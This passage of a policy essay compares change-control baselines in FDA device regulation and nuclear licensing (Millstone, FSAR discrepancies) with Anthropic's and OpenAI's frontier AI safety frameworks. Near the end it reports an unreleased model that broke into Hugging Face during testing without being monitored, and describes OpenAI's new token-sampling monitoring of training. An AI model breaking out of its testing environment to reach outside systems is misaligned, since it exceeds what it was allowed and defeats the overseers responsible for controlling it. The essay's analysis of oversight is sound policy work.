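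The FDA's current guidance for AI-enabled devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Like the December 2024 version, it recommends a plan with three parts. The first describes the planned modifications. The second, the modification protocol, gives the methods for developing and testing them, including the results each must achieve before release. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications and how the company will control the risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in their law firm's client summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers when a modification still requires a new submission.

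In the 2024 version, the FDA recommended that companies include only a limited number of modifications, each specific enough to test. A plan might allow a company to retrain the model on new data of the same kind, accept images from another make of scanner, or add an input such as the patient's age. The device has to keep its intended use. The company should also state how often it expects to update the device, whether the software will update itself, and whether every copy will change in the same way.

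The company submits the plan with the device, and the FDA has to be satisfied with each modification in the plan before authorising it. The authorisation letter gives the plan's title and version number, so it should be clear later which text the FDA accepted.

When the company wants to release an update, it checks whether the plan includes the modification and whether it made the modification as the protocol requires. If both are true, it records its analysis and releases the update. If a planned modification has not followed the protocol, for example because the retrained model missed a performance target, the company will probably need a new submission. Releasing the update without one would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA could seize the device or seek a court order. The company can decide not to make a planned modification without breaking the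 plan.

A company can also propose changes to the plan itself, such as lowering a performance target. The FDA expects that these changes will generally need its review, because they could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. It asks for a summary of the changes and, where feasible, a marked-up copy of the plan. The company therefore generally cannot loosen the plan without review to permit a modification it would otherwise rule out.

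Updates made under a plan don't automatically become a baseline for other products. Many devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to one already there. Under the statute, the maker of a later device must compare it with the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan. An updated version can be used for this comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. A nuclear plant's baseline, by contrast, includes changes that the operator approved on its own.

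### An example: software for diagnosing lung disease

Fibresolve, made by the American company Imvaria, analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe an update made under Fibresolve's plan. Several of them work for Imvaria.

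The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out). If that information is missing, the software falls back on the first version.

The plan required the update to meet the same targets as the original. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it identifies, had to be above 30 per cent. Its specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it rules out, had to be above 80 per cent. The company also had to show statistically that neither figure was more than ten percentage points lower than the original's.

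The company ran both versions on the 300 patients from its original study, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 per cent and specificity from 86.6 to 88.0 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for these changes ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1 for sensitivity, and from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 3.7 for specificity. Both intervals were well inside the ten-point margin. The company did not establish that the new version was better, but the plan did not require it to.

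If each new version only had to score within ten points of the last, the software could get steadily worse through a series of acceptable updates. The fixed minimums of 30 and 80 per cent limit how far it could decline. They would not prevent a decline in anything the tests failed to measure, and reusing the same patients for every update would make the tests less informative if the company began choosing models that happened to do well on those patients.

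It is less clear when the FDA authorised the plan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that it was part of the device's original authorisation, which they date to 2024. The FDA's database lists "Fibresolve (with PCCP)" as cleared on November 7, 2025, and in its letter for that clearance the agency confirms that it reviewed and cleared the plan. There may have been an earlier plan. The date matters because a company may use a plan only after the FDA has authorised it.

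Only 28 of the 168 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The European Union's AI Act also exempts changes that a provider defined at the first assessment of its system. But the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. If a phrase such as "improvements to accuracy" were enough, the exemption would cover almost any update.

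### How the baselines compare

The four baselines bind their makers to different things, and each leaves some questions that a comparison with it cannot answer.

| Baseline | What binds the maker | What a comparison with it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Type design: a description of a thing | The whole description | Why a part has the dimensions it has |
| Established conditions: a set of parameters | The parameters on the approved list | Whether something off the list matters after all |
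| Drug labeling: an exact text | The approved wording, though the maker may strengthen a warning before review | Whether following the advice prevents harm |
| Predetermined change control plan: a range of future changes | The listed modifications and the tests they must pass | Effects that the tests do not measure |

In the first three cases, most of the reasons are in other documents. An aircraft manufacturer submits the calculations that justify a part alongside the type design when it applies for approval, and the trials behind a drug warning are elsewhere in the drug application. A type design or a drug label is therefore a baseline, but not a safety basis on its own. It can still be useful without the reasons because the regulator has already examined them and can return to them if a change calls them into question.

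A predetermined change control plan contains more of its own justification, since it includes a risk assessment and the tests meant to control those risks. But the FDA can judge those tests only because it is reviewing a particular device with a known use and measured performance. For instance, the company based Fibresolve's ten-point margin on the first version's demonstrated performance.

Drug labeling is the closest of the four to a frontier AI safety framework in one respect, because the maker is changing a text. The hypothetical liver warning shows that two versions of a text can be ranked without engineering analysis if both are specific. To know whether a test every six months would have been enough, the FDA would still have to look at what happened to patients' livers.

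## What happens when the baseline is wrong or incomplete?

Each of these procedures assumes that the baseline matches what it is supposed to describe. In the mid-1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned that many final safety analysis reports (FSARs) did not match their plants. The trouble began at the Millstone power station in Connecticut.

### Refuelling at Millstone Unit 1

When a plant refuels, the operator moves some or all of the fuel from the reactor into a pool of water. The fuel still gives off heat, so the pool needs a cooling system. The more fuel the operator moves, and the sooner after shutdown, the more heat the system has to remove.

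In October 1993 Northeast Utilities, which ran Millstone, reported that Unit 1 had operated outside its design during refuelling. According to Thompson's *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (1997), the issue was that the amount of the core the company moved to the pool differed from what the FSAR and the analysis for an earlier licence amendment had assumed. In July 1995 the company applied for a new amendment that would let it move the whole core as its normal practice. That December it told the NRC how many times its refuelling had not matched its documents.

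A limit in the licence itself might have prevented this, but technical specifications usually did not cover pool cooling. Thompson noted that a specification tying the heat load to the cooling system's capacity would have preserved the design assumptions.

In August 1995 petitioners asked the NRC to shut down Unit 1. In December the agency required the company to explain, under oath, how it would make sure that the unit ran in accordance with its licence and FSAR. The company set up a team to find out why the FSAR was inaccurate. The team gave three root causes: the FSAR contained errors and omissions; the plant's administrative procedure would not have kept the FSAR accurate even if the staff had followed it precisely; and the staff did not fully understand how the licensing and design documents fitted together.

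The second cause, an inadequate procedure, is the most serious of the three because a record showing that everyone had followed the procedure was no evidence that the FSAR was right. If staff had skipped steps in a sound procedure, the company could have gone back and done the skipped work. The team warned that Millstone Units 2 and 3 and the company's Haddam Neck plant might have the same problem. In March 1996 the NRC sent the team's findings to every nuclear operator in the country, attached to *Reactor Operation Inconsistent with the Updated Final Safety Analysis Report* (1996).

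Some of Unit 1's hardware did not match its design either. The return pipes in the fuel pool were supposed to have half-inch holes to keep water from siphoning out. When the company refitted the pool in 1978 and again in 1988, it left the holes out of the work instructions. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) records that the unit ran without them until the company noticed in August 1995. During those years, anyone using the design documents to evaluate a change to the pool would have wrongly assumed that it had this protection.

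### Checking the other plants

The NRC looked at the other plants to see whether Millstone was an isolated case. From January 25 to April 26, 1996, its inspectors added an FSAR check to their routine inspections. They selected commitments from the relevant parts of the FSAR beforehand, then checked at the plant whether the operator had carried them into its design, procedures and practice.

Taylor (1996), in *Final Safety Analysis Report Inspection Results and Planned Improvements*, told the commissioners that inspectors had listed 219 discrepancies in 130 reports on 70 sites. They found at least one discrepancy at more than 85 per cent of the plants, although about a third of the inspections found none. The discrepancies divided almost equally among design, operations and procedures, and minor editorial or administrative matters.

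About 85 per cent of the 219 were minor. About 20 might require a change to the plant, so in most of the other cases the operator could presumably correct a document or a procedure instead. Eight warranted escalated enforcement, the NRC's procedure for more serious violations. Seven of these were design problems, and poor evaluation of changes under 10 CFR 50.59 was a significant root cause of all seven. The operator and the NRC were both slow to follow up in only one case, in which ventilation dampers installed backwards stayed that way for about four years.

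The staff also screened all 219 for risk, using only summary descriptions. They picked out seven with some potential significance, mostly because a single cause might disable duplicate sets of safety equipment. Inspectors had already recognised that all seven had some importance for safety.

These figures suggest that errors in FSARs were common and usually harmless. But the inspectors sampled each report for three months rather than reading all of it, and the count excludes errors that operators found in their own reviews. One operator alone found several hundred minor discrepancies in a thorough search of its FSAR.

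Taylor also cautioned that, even at the newest plants, the FSAR is only a small part of the information that makes up the design bases, meaning the functions each piece of equipment must perform and the values that bound its design. Most of the supporting material is in calculations, engineering studies and computer codes. A plant could therefore match its FSAR even if the calculations behind the FSAR were wrong. At some sites, including Millstone and Haddam Neck, the staff found much more significant deficiencies in the calculations and in modifications to the plant than in the FSARs.

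A later NRC study, *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, supports this. It found that event reports in which operators disclosed design-basis problems rose from 194 in 1995 to 377 in 1996 and 563 in 1997. Plants are unlikely to have deteriorated that quickly, and the increases coincided with NRC inspections and requests for information. Errors in the original design contributed to 70 per cent of the 1997 cases, so many of these problems already existed when the NRC licensed the plants. The study classed only a small fraction as potentially significant for risk.

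### What the FSAR leaves out

Omissions caused a different problem. A change requires evaluation only if it affects something the FSAR describes, so an operator with a thin FSAR has fewer changes to evaluate. Some plants were licensed with FSARs of just a few volumes, while others had FSARs many times larger. At least half of the operating plants had applied for their licences before the NRC published its standard guidance on what to include. Thompson, in the paper on 10 CFR 50.59 that he sent to the commissioners at the same time, called the result "uneven application" of the rule. The operator of an older plant could have more freedom to alter a piece of equipment than the operator of a newer one, because the older plant's FSAR described it in less detail.

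Operators had been updating their FSARs since 1980, but this did little to close the gap. An update only had to match the original's level of detail, and neither the NRC nor the industry had read the update rule as requiring operators to add the design bases they developed in response to later regulations and safety concerns. In 1992, the NRC staff found that an update usually cited the NRC letter that had raised a concern but left out the operator's analysis answering it.

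One such concern was station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant. Suppose an operator installed larger batteries to cope with a blackout but never added the blackout analysis to its FSAR. Ten years later, it wants to connect more equipment to those batteries. Several of the rule's criteria apply to accidents "previously evaluated" in the FSAR, and this plant's FSAR doesn't evaluate a blackout. The new equipment could drain the batteries sooner, and the operator could still correctly find that no accident in the FSAR had become worse.

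Some operators widened the gap by screening too narrowly. They stopped once they found that the FSAR did not mention the part they wanted to change. Reading the rule more broadly, as in the example of the pump's bearings, solves that problem only if the FSAR mentions the affected function somewhere, so it would not help with the batteries.

Errors in the baseline can mislead even an operator that screens changes carefully. The NRC's *Policy and Procedure for Enforcement Actions; Departures From FSAR* (1996) gives an example. An operator properly removes some equipment but forgets to delete it from the FSAR. Later, someone follows the rule in evaluating another change, but assumes the equipment is still there because the FSAR lists it, and wrongly concludes that the change does not need approval.

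When a plant does not match its FSAR, either the plant or the document may be wrong. The NRC let the operator either restore the plant to what the FSAR described or accept the plant as it was and evaluate the difference as a change. In 1997, the NRC staff proposed that an operator who passed up the first reasonable opportunity to make a repair should be treated as having chosen the second option. If the plant had never matched its FSAR, the NRC called the difference a "de facto" change and could cite the operator for it under 10 CFR 50.59.

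### What the NRC did

Thompson's report on Millstone proposed 18 actions. The staff wanted to go ahead with 12 immediately and postpone the other 6, which would have needed new or amended regulations or standards, until they knew more.

Several of the problems concerned commitments, which are promises that operators make to the NRC in letters, event reports and answers to violations. AI developers spread their promises over several documents too. Nuclear operators' commitments were not binding unless they were also in the licence or the NRC ordered the operator to keep them, and no rule governed changes to those outside the licence and the FSAR. The NRC often did not know whether an operator had kept a particular promise. This was harder to check because the agency put records more than four years old into storage, and its document system was hard to use and contained errors.

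The NRC once had a sensible policy for this. Under its old guidance to reviewers, a commitment that should not change without approval belonged in the licence, and one that the operator should evaluate before changing belonged in the FSAR. When the agency reissued the documents containing this guidance in 1989, it left the guidance out. The consequences showed at the Maine Yankee plant. NRC staff had approved the use of a computer code there on certain conditions but recorded those conditions only in their own evaluation, and the operator did not meet some of them.

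After Millstone, the NRC staff asked operators to label new commitments as such, encouraged them to follow an industry guideline on managing commitments, and began building a system to track them. The staff also considered making each operator gather its existing commitments and other licensing documents into one controlled document. The NRC had looked for volunteers to try this in 1991 and found none, and the staff had then audited 14 plants and advised against requiring it. In 1997 the staff again put off the requirement, and expected most of the long-term actions to fail the agency's test that a new requirement must substantially increase safety.

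The NRC made reading the FSAR a permanent part of preparing for inspections and told inspectors to pay more attention to whether operators kept it current. It also gave operators a reason to look for their own mistakes. Under the 1996 enforcement policy, the agency would normally take no action over errors that an operator found through a voluntary review, even quite serious ones, if the operator fixed them and searched for others with the same cause. This usually didn't apply if the operator waited for an inspector to find the errors.

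None of this would reveal whether the calculations behind an FSAR were right. To check them, the NRC sent teams of its own engineers and specialists from architect-engineering firms to examine the original design of selected plants. Each year it budgeted $4.5 million for twelve of these inspections. It also wrote to all power plant operators to ask why they believed their plants and procedures matched the design bases. In 1992 the NRC had recommended, but not required, that operators review their design documents.

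The staff still had to decide what the change rule should use as its baseline. Callan (1997), in *Integration and Evaluation of Results from Recent Lessons-Learned Reviews*, set out five options. One would have let operators remove unnecessary material from their FSARs while they added what was missing, starting with whatever mattered most for risk. Another would have replaced the criteria for judging changes with an NRC list of the essential elements of each plant's licensing basis. Operators would have needed approval only for changes to items on the list. The staff noted that the list would be hard to draw up and that operators might make large changes to anything left off it. Callan recommended a gradual approach that kept the FSAR as the baseline, improved the updates, and amended the criteria.

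### Six properties of a usable baseline

The nuclear failures, together with the practices of aircraft, drug and device makers, suggest that a baseline needs six properties.

| A baseline should be | Meaning | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Identified and versioned | Anyone can tell which text applied on a given date | Two people compare the same change with different texts |
| Specific | A reader can tell whether a change departs from it, and in which direction | Nobody can say whether "monitor periodically" is stricter than "monitor as appropriate" |
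| Complete for its purpose | It covers whatever could affect the decision about a change | The operator weakens its blackout batteries without an evaluation |
| True to practice | It matches the plant, product or conduct as it is | The operator relies on equipment that is no longer there |
| Backed by an analysis | It includes or points to the reasons why its terms are good enough | The operator cannot tell whether 700 gallons a minute was the minimum or had room to spare |
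| Accepted by someone other than its author | An outsider with authority has judged the analysis adequate | A drug company leaves an important parameter off its list of binding conditions |

The first is the easiest to achieve. The *MPS-1 DSAR*, the later safety report for Millstone Unit 1, has a revision history with columns for each change's document number, date, section and summary. Any organisation that publishes a document could do the same.

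Each detail added to make a baseline more complete is another the operator has to keep accurate. The third property is therefore completeness for a purpose. The NRC's enforcement policy gives the example of an operator that moves a sewer line shown in its FSAR without the evaluation the rule technically requires. The agency would treat the lapse as minor because the line has no bearing on safety. The "established conditions" in drug applications avoid this problem, but choosing them takes analysis, so this kind of completeness depends on the fifth property.

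An outside reviewer can accept an analysis that is wrong. In 1997, original design errors came to light at plants the NRC had accepted. But the NRC's reviews had left a record of what the licensees had claimed and what the agency had relied on, which inspectors could consult decades later.

### Which failures could the system survive?

For years, the nuclear industry's change rule contained vague terms, such as "margin of safety". Operators and the NRC sometimes disagreed about whether a change needed approval, but operators kept evaluating changes.

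The system also survived isolated errors and out-of-date text. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, some licences limited control-room operators to eight-hour shifts. Much of the industry later moved to twelve-hour shifts, and most plants had the old limit changed or deleted. A few overlooked it and broke their licences, with no harm to safety. When the NRC learned of one case, it reviewed every plant's licence conditions and dealt with the other discrepancies.

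Omissions were more dangerous, because a comparison with the FSAR would not reveal them. The NRC could tolerate them only because it had other sources that could show what the FSAR left out, such as design inspections and the correspondence file it kept for each plant.

At Millstone the baseline became unusable. The plant departed from its documents, the documents contained errors, some of the underlying calculations were unsound, and the procedure for keeping the FSAR accurate did not work. Even if a proposed change agreed with the FSAR in every detail, the NRC could infer very little about the plant from that. At Unit 2 the company's review found so many discrepancies in the systems needed to unload the reactor that the NRC questioned whether the company was ready to remove the fuel.

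The three units stayed shut for reasons beyond bad documents. In December 1997 the NRC proposed a fine of $2.1 million, though it found no actual harm to public health. Of that, $1 million was for failing to correct problems and $500,000 was for engineering violations, including those in the design documents and the FSAR. The NRC also found that managers had discouraged employees from raising concerns and that the company had discriminated against some who did. Better documents would not have fixed that, but a company that ignores reports of mismatches will not keep its baseline accurate for long, so the two failures probably reinforced each other.

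No American nuclear power plant receives an operating licence without analysis and outside acceptance. New drugs and device makers' plans for future changes also need both. Because regulators require these before change control can be used, none of these cases can show how a system would work without them.

The company could repair the baseline, but it took a great deal of work. For Unit 3 it re-established the design and licensing bases of 88 systems. The NRC had also ordered it to have an outside firm verify the results. Callan (1998), in *Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3*, reported that the firm, Sargent & Lundy, spent about 160,000 engineering hours on the verification, or roughly 80 years of work for one person. It examined 15 of the systems in detail and checked the critical design characteristics of the 22 needed to limit the consequences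 of accidents. It also reviewed about 300 past changes that the company had made outside its main design procedure, such as revisions to drawings and instrument settings.

By May 21, 1998, the firm had still found 18 places where the unit departed from its design or licensing basis, and had filed 580 reports of smaller errors in calculations and drawings. None of them would have stopped a safety system from doing its job. Callan acknowledged that the systems the firm had not fully reviewed probably contained similar errors, but the staff judged the baseline good enough for Unit 3 to restart.

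## What do AI developers' safety frameworks fix in writing today?

A framework can serve as a baseline only for what its text settles. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written down a good deal about when they will test a model, what they will publish and who decides, but they have committed to much less on how safe a dangerous model has to be.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as the latest on its policy page, last updated on December 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, dated April 15, 2025. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023. Two weeks later OpenAI was still using version 2 to classify a new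 model.

Both documents contain thresholds, safeguards, procedures and decision rights. Some of the wording in each category is firm and some is soft.

| | Firm | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Anthropic: AI could replace all its researchers at a cost "within a factor of 5" | OpenAI: a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with a weapon |
| Safeguards | Anthropic, on existing protections against weapons misuse: "equally or more robust measures over time" | Anthropic, on its recommendations for the industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
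| Procedures | Anthropic: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | OpenAI, on outside testing: "when available and feasible" |
| Decision rights | Anthropic: the chief executive and one other officer "will make the ultimate determination" | OpenAI: its advisory group "may opt to get independent expert opinion" |

### Thresholds

Anthropic's framework has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one AI that automates research. A model crosses the lower weapons threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. The higher weapons threshold, for novel weapons, is more exact because Anthropic explains its terms in footnotes. To cross it, a model must be able to replace one of a small number ("e.g., hundreds")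 of world-leading specialists for a team with perhaps millions of dollars, and the resulting weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

The automated-research threshold is the most quantitative. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could fully replace its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities are improving at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

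If capabilities normally improve by a factor of *g* in a year, doubling the rate means one year brings two years' progress, a factor of *g*². In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be roughly 9², or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

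To apply this test, someone has to decide how to measure capabilities in aggregate, decide what rate of progress would be normal, and separate the effect of automation from that of extra staff or computing power. Anthropic compares the current rate with the one it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

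This difficulty arose in practice in autumn 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive non-public data, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

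The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy lets it count a doubling that it either observes or expects. But an outsider with the policy and a list of model scores could not have worked out when the company would declare the threshold met.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for the same danger, AI self-improvement, is met if AI produces an advance like the one from o1 to o3, two earlier OpenAI models, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and if that pace can be sustained for several months. A "superhuman research-scientist agent" also meets the threshold, even if the speed-up has not yet appeared. The two companies measure different things, so OpenAI's fivefold acceleration is not necessarily more demanding than Anthropic's doubling. People could also disagree about which advance is comparable to the one from o1 to o3.

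### Safeguards

Anthropic lists its safeguards in a table, with one column for what it plans to do and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not use the developer's product or a stolen model to make catastrophe significantly more likely. Developers should be able to make the same argument about their own malicious employees, with controls that bind even the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations if its competitors do not.

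The commitments in the company's own column are more modest, and many are worded as "we will". For instance, Anthropic says it will keep comprehensive logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. It also says it will improve its internal red-teaming until its own testers find more ways to defeat its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them.

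Not all of these promises are as firm as they sound. According to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy and in related documents. One of those documents is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic publishes and updates. The policy calls these goals "not hard commitments", and the red-teaming promise is one of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of January 1, 2027 for that goal and "moderate confidence" in reaching it. Anthropic completed it in October 2026. If Anthropic had failed, the policy would have required it to discuss the failure. Anthropic also said it would try not to lower goals simply because it couldn't reach them.

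Anthropic makes a firmer promise about its existing weapons safeguards. It will maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, which include filters on what a model may answer, access controls and measures against theft. The specifics may change, but new measures must be at least as robust as those they replace, and the filters at least as robust as the company's first set. Like the drug-labeling rule, this allows changes in one direction only. Testing is still needed to establish whether a new filter is as robust as the old one, and a new filter may block one kind of attack better and another worse.

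OpenAI is firm about when it needs safeguards but much less firm about what they must achieve. It says they must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An appendix gives examples, which OpenAI says are not a definitive checklist. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the safeguards sections do not state a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

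OpenAI does also promise to identify the ways a proposed deployment could cause severe harm, choose safeguards for each, and set a threshold for how well each safeguard must work. But it sets these thresholds separately for each deployment, so someone with only the framework would not know whether a filter that stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests is good enough.

### Procedures and decision rights

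Anthropic's procedures are the easiest part of its policy to check. The company must produce a Risk Report every three to six months, share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, and commission an outside review of its compliance with the policy's main procedures about once a year. When Anthropic changes the policy, it must publish the new version by its effective date and list the differences.

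Exact terms like these make even small lapses visible. In a 2024 review, summarized in the history on its policy page, Anthropic found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The policy at the time required them every three months. If it had required them only "regularly", the delay would not have counted as a lapse.

The conditions that trigger these procedures are often less exact. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version is significantly redacted. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. After the November filing, Anthropic considered the threshold met but did not think its newest released model met it, so it is unclear whether this duty had begun. Under the policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps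 oversee the company, can also ask for a review at any time.

Before deploying any model its framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests and reports the results to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. OpenAI has set in advance the test scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. The final determination also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a score alone does not decide whether the model has reached the threshold. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the advisory group decides.

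Both companies specify who makes the final decision to go ahead. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends, the company's leadership approves or rejects, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow. They then inform the board and the trust, which must themselves approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks other developers already impose. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation".

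Under these two frameworks, employees of the company that wrote an unclear phrase interpret it. A nuclear operator also interprets its own safety analysis report each time it evaluates a change, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can later find that the operator was wrong.

### How twelve frameworks scored

SaferAI carried out a much wider comparison in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria were grouped into risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. For each developer and criterion, SaferAI recorded a score, supporting quotations, its reasoning and a suggested improvement.

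Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers calculated that a developer would score 54 per cent if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice that any of the twelve had written down.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
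| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because developers can copy arrangements that other industries already use. The median developer scored zero on having a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The combined score is lowest for analysis and evaluation, where Stelling and colleagues think the methods needed may not exist yet. Copying their peers' best practices would therefore help developers much more in settling who makes decisions than in settling how much risk is acceptable.

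Every developer scored below 25 per cent on risk tolerance, which the researchers define as the greatest risk a developer will accept, stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. They found words such as "severe" and "acceptable" used without measurable conditions. This matters particularly for change control, because outsiders can check a changed framework against an explicit tolerance to see whether it has been weakened, while a developer that has never stated how much risk it accepts can accept more without contradicting itself.

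These percentages reflect what developers have written, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires. The scoring also involves judgement, and the benchmark is an ideal drawn partly from much older industries. A framework can score low because it omits many desirable things, even if its commitments are clear. One with a promising section on every topic might score well and still be hard to compare with its successor.

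Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is also a poor guide to version 3.4 of its policy. The study appeared in 2025, when the policy was in its second generation, and Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026. The rewrite introduced the roadmap, the Risk Reports and the separate column of recommendations for the industry.

### Five kinds of looseness

Critics often call frameworks vague, but the word covers at least five different problems.

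Borderline terms, such as "significantly help", clearly apply in some cases, clearly do not in others, and are disputed in between. A model that can only repeat a school textbook does not significantly help anyone build a biological weapon, while one that guides a novice through every step does. More evidence can settle a disputed case. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By September 1, after further evaluations, *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had.

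Missing numbers are a separate problem that more evidence would not solve. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It does not say how unlikely such harm must be for its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Even if everyone agreed that a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing severe harm this year, they could not tell from the framework whether OpenAI may release it.

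A precise sentence can still leave a developer discretion. If an Anthropic employee reports a breach of the policy, and the company confirms both the breach and a material safety risk, it "will promptly notify the Board" and "may provide public notice". People are unlikely to argue about what public notice means, but the company doesn't have to give it. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions, including pausing development.

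Some safeguards have not yet been specified. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt is one of the firmest instructions in either framework, but OpenAI writes the standard for lifting it. The company must also reduce the risk sufficiently during development, but the framework gives no number for what is sufficient.

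OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it first. OpenAI paused work on Astra in August, when it suspected that the model might be Critical. It later confirmed the level in an announcement that also discussed the safeguards it would require. There it cited the 2025 version of the framework, which did not yet include a standard for Critical models, so anyone who wanted to know what OpenAI now required of such a model had to look outside the framework.

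Standards set relative to competitors can change without anyone editing the text. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its requirements, but the last one makes its minimum depend on the other developer's safeguards.

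Anthropic considers competitors mainly to decide when it must be more cautious. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match or exceed those measures, again delaying if necessary. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry, with each developer citing the others as justification.

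OpenAI's competitor clause combines three of these problems: a borderline term ("meaningfully"), discretion ("could adjust") and a standard that depends on a rival. Replacing "meaningfully" with a number would leave the other two.

### Commitments made elsewhere

Developers also make promises in blog posts, model assessments and essays by their executives. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. Its policy at the time required such an analysis only after a model crossed a particular research threshold. Anthropic promised the reports whether or not a model crossed it, because ruling out a crossing had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like", as the company wrote in February 2026. The promise was stricter than the policy and partly made up for the vague threshold.

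In August 2026, after an unreleased model that OpenAI had not been monitoring broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger monitoring and security alongside the Astra findings. According to Constantin, the new monitoring system samples every token, the small units of text a model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. It adds roughly 20 per cent to computing costs. OpenAI made it mandatory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on all its models above a certain capability. It also paused about two weeks of such training and put its largest training run on hold.

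These requirements are more specific than most of the Preparedness Framework. An outsider could more easily find out whether a given training run had the monitoring than whether its risks were sufficiently minimized. But the requirements came with no version number, and the framework's rules for evaluating safeguards do not mention them.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with new laws in California and the European Union. It has its own section on updates and approval. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Anyone tracking OpenAI's commitments therefore has to follow at least two formal texts as well as the announcements.

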